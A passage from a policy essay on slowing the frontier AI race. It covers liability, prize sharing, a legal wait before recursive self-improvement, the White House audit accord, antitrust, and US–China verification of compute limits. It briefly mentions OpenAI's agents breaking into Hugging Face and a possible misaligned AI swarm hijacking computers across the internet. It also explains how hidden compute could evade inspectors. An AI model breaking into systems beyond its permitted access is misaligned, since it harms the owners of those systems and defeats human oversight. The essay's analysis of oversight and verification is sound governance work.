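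Lawsuits are a limited deterrent because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned AI swarm might take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company worth $1.5 trillion could pay for that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to be careful. The threat adds almost no reason to prevent a catastrophe that would destroy the company anyway.

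Amodei's insistence on fault would also leave a careful company with little reason to consider the extra danger of building models faster. If it took reasonable care with each model, it wouldn't pay for any harm its models still caused. Strict liability would make it consider that danger, because it would have to pay whether or not it was careless.

Companies could also shrink the prize by agreeing in advance to share it. In the main calculation of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the winner gets 4 and each of the two losers gets 1. If the winner had to give a quarter of its 4 to the losers, it would keep 3 and they would have 1.5 each, so the advantage of winning would halve from 3 to 1.5. By Gan's formulas, the companies would then cut the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%.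 A tax that took two thirds of the prize and left the losers alone would have the same effect, without raising the suspicion that competitors who pool their profits have stopped competing.

Power is harder to divide than money, because a company that won the race and shared its profits would still decide what its AI did. The 2017 argument among OpenAI's founders was about control.

OpenAI made a more drastic promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. If companies could trust each other to do this when they fell behind, the leader could slow down near the end without fear of being overtaken. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival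 is careful enough and close enough, and a company that has spent years trying to beat a rival is a poor judge of either. Nobody outside the company can force it to keep the promise, and its investors would have strong reasons to object if it tried.

### Publishing every finding

Gan also considers a rule requiring every company to immediately publish whatever it learns about making AI more capable. They would all then have the same knowledge, so none could get ahead, and speed would no longer improve any company's odds of winning the prize.

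Full publication would also remove the hazard externality. If one of three companies did more research, it would bring the shared finish forward by a third as much as if all three did, and raise the shared danger by a third as much. Because both effects shrink in the same proportion, the company would face the same trade-off between danger and delay as all three would under a common rule, so research would fall to that rule's level.

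Gan calls this an ideal that real publication would fall short of, since companies might publish late, keep some research private, or hand their findings to foreign rivals. If companies published three months late, one could still get up to three months ahead, which by Gan's formula would raise its chance of winning the prize from 33% to 39%. Companies would have a strong reason to hide their best ideas, and inspectors may find ideas harder to detect than a training run that uses a whole data centre.

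Full publication would cause a worse problem abroad. Chinese companies already stay close behind American ones partly by copying their models, and with full publication they would no longer need to. The United States would lose the lead that Amodei wants to use for safety work. Publishing only safety methods would avoid most of this, but the race would continue.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

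In November Amodei proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he had already wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) adds that the tests would apply only to models above a compute threshold, and that the government could block unsafe releases.

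The speed limit goes beyond testing. It would require every frontier company to wait, as Anthropic has promised to, before using a new model to improve later ones, even if the new model had passed every test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines full recursive self-improvement as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait could grow over time.

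Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14 days left him almost speechless. He had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks he should have written 85 instead of 50.

His complaint is fair for Anthropic's own wait but weaker for the proposed law. He assumes that six more generations of models follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days come to less than three months, while six of 60 to 90 days come to 12 to 18 months. In September Amodei thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait. Companies could also reduce the number of waits by training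 fewer models and making each one a larger step, which might be more dangerous.

Congress would have to decide whether such a law should override state laws. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed. State legislators such as Bores, who complained about OpenAI's lobbying against compulsory audits, have reason to protect that freedom. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass safety and transparency rules without shielding the leading companies from competition. A large state such as California can also hold rivals to the same rules, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all want customers there.

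The international organisation OpenAI proposed in June would cover more rivals than an American law but would take longer to set up.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred promises to laws. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The same day, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

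Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that it was described as "morally binding". It doesn't require companies to publish the audits. Gan notes that the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. The auditors may therefore end up checking the companies against standards the companies wrote themselves.

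The accord also leaves each company free to go as fast as it likes. Gan treats the audits as a way to make companies do more safety work, and finds that the companies would race faster in response. Safer models make each month of delay less valuable, while the reward for being first stays the same.

| Rule in Gan's model | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
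| No rule | 50% | 75% |
| Every company spends 10% of compute on safety | 59% | 68% |
| Every company spends 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| Sharing halves the prize | 8% | 49% |
| Common speed limit, or immediate full publication | 0.06% | 6% |

If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the companies would speed up, so the chance of catastrophe would fall to 66% rather than 63%.

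A drop from 75% to 54% would still be a large gain from audits alone, and Gan's figure may understate that gain. A company that uses 25% of its compute for safety and 75% for research has none left to serve its customers. The model allows this only because it doesn't count sales during the takeoff. A real company that needed revenue couldn't speed up as much, so more of the safety gain would remain.

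The accord is less certain to lead to so much safety work. Nothing in it requires a company to raise its safety spending, let alone to five times Gan's starting level of 5%. Audits might matter more in court, where an auditor's written warning would make it hard for a company to claim that it had taken reasonable care. A voluntary audit could therefore make liability more effective, though a company that expected this might prefer an auditor who wrote little down.

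Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering giving the accord legal force. That would stop companies from dropping its audits when they became inconvenient. But the law wouldn't slow anyone down unless it also let auditors or the government delay a model that failed.

### When competitors may agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. One company may still slow down, and others may copy it if each decides independently. A temporary pause like Irving's would therefore be lawful. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that would limit them all, and they have considerable freedom to share safety research and write technical standards. An agreement on how fast to improve their products is much riskier, because customers would get less for their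 money than they would under competition.

Four customers have already sued over such an alleged agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, a class action filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an AP report, explains that they object to the companies agreeing to slow down together, but not to any company deciding by itself to slow down for safety.

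The plaintiffs' evidence comes almost entirely from public statements. Amodei wrote in his September essay that companies would need a narrow government waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or a law. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that this sequence shows the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

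Lehane's remark may be the most useful to the plaintiffs, because agreeing with an essay in public doesn't commit anyone to a particular speed. The companies' best defence would be that they never had a deal. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November, and Anthropic presented its later training delay as its own decision. That defence is rather embarrassing, because the same facts make critics doubt the September calls.

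The government could give permission in several ways. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which says whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement, and the Federal Trade Commission can give an advisory opinion. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed a group of antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Hardly any want Congress to write a special exemption, but many would welcome guidance or a letter. One expert warns of industries that set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

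Good intentions may not be enough in court. Another of the experts cites *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against engineers who had banned competitive bidding. The engineers said that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that as a reason to suppress competition.

A letter from the Justice Department would reassure companies about legal action by the department, but customers could still sue. Existing law offers some help, since courts weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standards work instead of condemning them automatically. That might protect a joint body that wrote safety tests, but it is much less clear that it would protect an agreed limit on research. Even the accord's standard-setting meetings could raise antitrust problems.

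Congress could still set the limit itself. If a law specified how long each company had to wait, the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. That is harder to say of Anthropic because Amodei proposed legislation in November, and a company that wanted only a private deal would have little reason to ask for a law and inspectors. But a law could take years, and the antitrust problem is most serious until one passes.

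### Rules that don't protect the leaders

A rule that applies to every company can also protect those that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Chen makes the more familiar complaint that the largest companies can afford compliance costs that would put a small competitor out of business.

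Thresholds deal with most of the second complaint. Amodei's proposed tests would exempt any company that trained its models with less than a set amount of compute. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that builds products on other companies' models would escape both. The government could also pay for the audits of new companies that crossed a threshold, or charge the largest developers a fee to cover them.

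Thresholds don't help a company like Meta, which is behind the leaders but large enough for every rule to apply to it. If every frontier company had to spend the same share of its compute on research, the company with the most compute would stay ahead, and the current ranking could last for years.

A waiting period can be fairer to the companies that are behind, depending on its wording. Anthropic's pledge covers only a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If Congress copied those words, the leader would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using its best model for research, while a follower could use a slightly weaker one immediately. Narrowing the leader's advantage would make first place less valuable, so the rule would reduce the greed term as well as the speed. An independent body would have to decide which models advanced the frontier, because each company would want to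 say that its own fell just short.

Anthropic, as one of the leaders, would lose the most from that wording. Karpf would have less reason to suspect that Anthropic wanted to protect its position if it supported the wording in Congress, and more reason if it lobbied for a wait that held back the companies behind it just as much.

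## Agreements between the United States and China

American law can't bind Chinese companies, so slowing them would take an agreement with Beijing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, observes that countries may refuse to restrict their own companies unless they can see their rivals doing the same. An agreement therefore has to work even for a government that expects the other side to cheat.

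### What a suspicious state needs

A suspicious government needs an agreement to have a limit clear enough that both sides would recognise a breach, a way to discover a breach in time, and a response that would leave the cheating side worse off. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has settled the first two for plutonium. It treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to notice within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one by one as possible models for AI, though nobody has agreed on an AI equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold.

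Negotiators could limit the number of AI chips, which is the easiest limit to check, but most chips do harmless work for ordinary customers. A cap on the compute used in any one training run would target the danger more closely. The cap would have to fall over time, though, because better methods let developers do more with the same compute. A ban on letting AI build its own successors would target the danger directly, but inspectors could enforce it only if they knew what the chips were computing.

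How quickly inspectors must discover a breach depends on how much the cheat can gain in the meantime. Suppose a country hides some of its chips, and that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model. If an agreement holds both countries to a fraction *s* of racing speed, each may openly use *s*² of the research compute it would use in a race. A country that secretly adds a further fraction *h* gains

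12(√(*s*² + *h*) − *s*)

months of progress a year, measured at racing speed.

| Hidden compute (*h*) | Agreed speed is half | Agreed speed is a quarter | Agreed stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 months | 0.2 months | 1.2 months |
| 5% | 0.6 months | 1.0 months | 2.7 months |
| 20% | 2.0 months | 3.1 months | 5.4 months |

A stricter agreement requires a more complete count of chips. If both countries agree to go at half speed, a country that hides 5% of its research compute gains less than three weeks a year on the other. If they agree to stop, hiding the same share gains it nearly three months a year. Even at that rate, China would need more than two and a half years to catch up if it started seven months behind, the average gap Epoch AI found. The calculation assumes that the two countries would race at the same speed and that nobody finds a much more efficient method.

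China would need to detect cheating sooner than the United States would, because China is already behind and American cheating would widen the gap from the first day.

An agreement deters cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain. If a country gains *G* when its cheating succeeds and loses *F* when inspectors catch it in time, the chance of catching it in time must exceed *G*/(*G* + *F*). That is 50% when the gain and the penalty are equal, and 90% when the gain is nine times as large. Sanctions alone wouldn't deter a state that expected cheating to bring it lasting domination of the world, because that would be worth far more than any trade sanction could cost it. To deter such a state, the other side would have to be able to catch up or stop the project.

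The simplest response to cheating is to catch up, since the honest country only has to resume its own work. That threat may be enough in an assurance game, where each country prefers to keep the agreement as long as the other does, so the two mainly need reliable information about each other.

### What inspectors could check

The most thorough study of how they might get that information is *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers will be able to train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. According to the study, two states could already verify a deal to share knowledge of AI risks if they accepted some risk of misuse. They couldn't yet verify rules about what each other's data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious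 effort. Rules for AI weapons would still be hard to verify even then.

Inspectors would probably start by counting chips. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November. With their servers and cooling, they would draw very roughly 800 megawatts, nearly as much as a nuclear reactor produces. Satellites and electricity records would reveal a single site of that size, but if the owners divided the chips among 60 sites, each site would look like an ordinary data centre. Inspectors would therefore have to track new chips from the few factories that make them and find the older ones, including those that smugglers deliberately left unrecorded.

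A complete count still wouldn't show whether a chip was answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Harack and colleagues describe a way to find out without exposing either country's secrets:

1. As a data centre works, its hardware produces "cryptographic commitments", short strings that fix exactly what code and data it used without revealing them.
2. The country later sends the real code and data to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together.
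3. The neutral data centre confirms that the material matches the commitments, then runs tests on it. The inspecting country can keep the tests secret.
4. Both countries learn whether the work obeyed the rules, and nothing else.

Parts of this system already exist, but no country has put them together.

| Tool | Condition in mid-2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power records and spying | In use | Can't reliably show what chips compute |
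| Human inspectors and access to staff | Fairly quick to set up | Can be unreliable, and may expose secrets |
| Confidential computing, which shields data while a chip works on it | Built into some leading AI chips | Uncertain resistance to the most sophisticated attacks |
| Recorders on data-centre networks | Not built; perhaps several months' focused work | Unknown cost and difficulty at large scale |
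| Neutral data centre | Not built | Has to be secure against both countries |
| New monitoring circuits inside AI chips | Not built; several years away | Hard to prove that they have no hidden purpose |

Even if governments had started work when the study was published, five years would take them to 2030. Harack and colleagues warn that without political will, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable. If governments don't build verification tools until they want an agreement, they may be unable to check whether the other side is complying. Building the tools early doesn't require either country to trust the other or slow its AI development.

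### Missiles and microbes

In arms control, inspectors solved a similar problem in one case and were not allowed to try in another. In 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

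Each side declared where its missiles were. Inspectors from the other side visited to count them, watched their destruction and could return at short notice. The most awkward site was a factory at Votkinsk in Russia, which assembled a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, that looked partly like the banned SS-20. For 13 years American inspectors watched the factory gate and could X-ray the canisters that came out. Soviet, and later Russian, inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

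The right to inspect ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of secretly testing a banned cruise missile starting in the late 2000s. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention, then set up a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, that employed tens of thousands of people on a secret weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Two years later, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak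 of 1979*, by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, mapped the victims' locations and showed that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Without inspectors, a country that complied also could not prove it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote after he defected that he had long believed the Americans were running a secret biological weapons programme too, although they had given theirs up in 1969.

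AI chips resemble missiles in that they are physical objects, only a few factories make the best ones, and inspectors can count them. The missile treaty also shows that rivals can accept unequal cuts, which matters because the United States has far more compute to limit than China. But the treaty banned every missile in its class, so a single one was proof of cheating. An agreement on AI would leave millions of chips in legal use, and inspectors would face the Votkinsk problem in every large data centre.

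Research on better AI methods is more like research on germs, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building and the same work can serve good or bad purposes. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with a few thousand chips, counting hardware would no longer be enough to verify an AI treaty, and the treaty would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention. An agreement made while dangerous models still need enormous data centres would therefore be much easier to check than a later one.

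### A negotiated slowdown

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends a course of action for the United States and China called Plan A. In the scenario, the two governments make a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime for AI the "linchpin" of the plan. Governments and auditors begin by tracking large data centres and major shipments of chips, as Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. The deal bans runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves itself faster than people can follow, but not AI itself. The hope, quoted in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), is that several companies in several countries will keep "scaling slowly and safely". Alignment research also continues.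 Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and according to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy still roughly doubles every year.

Plan A would weaken both reasons to race. It would track chips, which reduces the fear that a rival has a secret project, and spread the technology among several companies and countries, which reduces how much any one of them could gain by winning.

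The main objection is that no real government would behave this well. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten called the assumption of consistently good American decisions "fantastic". The commenter added that only Richard Nixon, a right-wing president, could have opened relations with China, and wondered who could arrange this deal. Kokotajlo's group can reply that the plan is a recommendation, not a forecast. They wrote it as a detailed story to test whether the steps fit together, a method that Lawfare's podcast on the plan calls "scenario scrutiny".

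The reply is fair, but it doesn't settle the reader's question. Trump looks rather like the president the reader had in mind, since he is right-wing and on warm terms with Xi, though he doesn't want the limit. Even if he changed his mind, a formal treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and a later president could withdraw. China would have to weigh that risk before it let inspectors in.

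The plan also depends on tools that don't exist yet. The two countries could start with a register of chips and a modest limit, under which a small hidden stock of chips would bring little advantage. They could then tighten the limit as the tools improved. By the AI Futures Project's own dates, they would have about four years to reach that stage.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way for the two countries to restrain each other without signing an agreement. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang had taken out his "AI War" advertisement two months earlier. They argue that if a great power saw a rival building an AI that could dominate it, it would sabotage the project, first by quietly degrading training runs, then if necessary by openly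 attacking data centres with computer viruses or even missiles. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

The threat of sabotage can deter a country from racing even if sabotage might fail, but it must be more reliable when the prize is larger. In the simple game with no danger in it, a country got 4 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint. If sabotage would leave the racer with 0, restraint becomes the better choice once sabotage has more than a 25% chance of working. If racing alone were worth 20, because the winner would dominate everyone, sabotage would need more than an 85% chance.

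Its biggest weakness is that nobody has said what would trigger an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but people can disagree for months about whether a training run is a bid for domination. A state may act too late if it waits for certainty, or start a war over an ordinary product if it acts on suspicion. This uncertainty is another reason, besides those Rendall and colleagues give, to doubt that a rival would attack at all.

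Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that states can make the standoff more stable. They can tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, begin with small covert attacks that leave room to back down, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These precautions are sensible, but a state that tells its rival which projects it won't tolerate has to define a limit and detect breaches of it, which is most of what a treaty requires. Sabotage then serves as the penalty for a breach, and it is a frightening penalty because it could stop the forbidden project.

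The threat of sabotage also makes inspection harder. A country that expects attacks on its data centres has good reason to scatter and bury them and keep their locations secret. If the two governments wanted both inspections and a threat of sabotage, they would have to promise not to attack any site that inspectors had cleared.

### Keeping the lead while talking

The Trump administration's approach is closest to a third design, in which the United States stays ahead, limits China's access to chips, and negotiates from that position. Before Xi's September visit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, favoured keeping American leverage and avoiding strategic concessions. In November Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve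 humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

This policy needs no new institutions and protects the United States if the talks fail. Its supporters can add that a country with a secure lead can slow down without falling behind, and that China has more reason to negotiate if it can't expect to win.

The objection is that China gets nothing for agreeing, a complaint Chinese commentators had already made about Amodei's September plan. For China, a limit that preserved an American lead would make its present inferiority permanent. American leverage may also decline as China replaces American chips with its own. Bessent noted a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China built its own chips, though he thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". If he is right, Washington has time to bargain, though that time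 shrinks each year.

The United States can bargain with export controls only if it is willing to relax them in return for concessions. An obvious concession to seek is inspection. Washington could license sales of better chips to registered data centres with recorders on their networks, so that each sale added to the number of chips inspectors could monitor. Chinese companies would then have a reason to welcome inspectors, but the United States would give up part of its lead. An administration that considers the lead the whole point of the policy won't make that trade. Its talks with China can still reduce accidents and misunderstandings, but they can't lead to a joint slowdown.

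The offer would also have to require American data centres to admit inspectors. China has little reason to register its chips while American companies can race in private, and most of the world's AI compute is American.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi have met three times this year. At their summit in Beijing in May, they discussed AI regulation and agreed to launch talks between the two governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that the meeting made the discussion of AI more pragmatic. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

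Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the only text on AI that both governments have published from these meetings. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists it seventh of eight items. The two countries established an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", set its next exchange for November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House's version is nearly identical but uses the term "super intelligence" for AI.

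The text contains no limits on AI and no provision for inspections. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

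The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese power stations, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American government. A prompt warning could give them a reason not to retaliate. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also relies on each side to report its own accidents, and a government may lie about an accident that exposes a secret programme, as Soviet officials did with their story about contaminated meat.

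Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on advanced chips. The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only major operations. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports no such agreement, only Xi's call for coordination to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Harack and colleagues found this kind of agreement the hardest to verify, because inspectors would need access to weapons.

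| Subject | How firm it was by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular AI Dialogue | In both governments' September texts |
| Channel for AI incidents | In both texts, without public rules for using it |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Announced by Bessent, but absent from Xinhua's report |
| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Bessent's expectation for the dialogue |
| Limit on the speed of AI development | In neither text |

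Of these subjects, sharing test methods may do the most to prepare for a slowdown. Disagreement about the danger can by itself start a race, and governments might disagree less if their experts had run the same tests and seen the same failures. The two countries would also need to agree on tests before a neutral data centre could run them.

In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen says it is easier to make progress on farm trade than on AI or chips, and that early successes in farm trade could build trust. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

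Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it for a wider agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The proposal does not include a limit on the speed of AI development. Since the G20 works by consensus, Trump or Xi could weaken any text they thought went too far.

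But both countries belong to the G20, and somebody has to build the equipment for independent checks. If the Compact got its members to fund a trial of network recorders and a small neutral data centre, that would help a later slowdown more than another declaration that humans must stay in control. China and the United States have already endorsed that principle in their own ways, but neither can yet check what the other is doing in its data centres.
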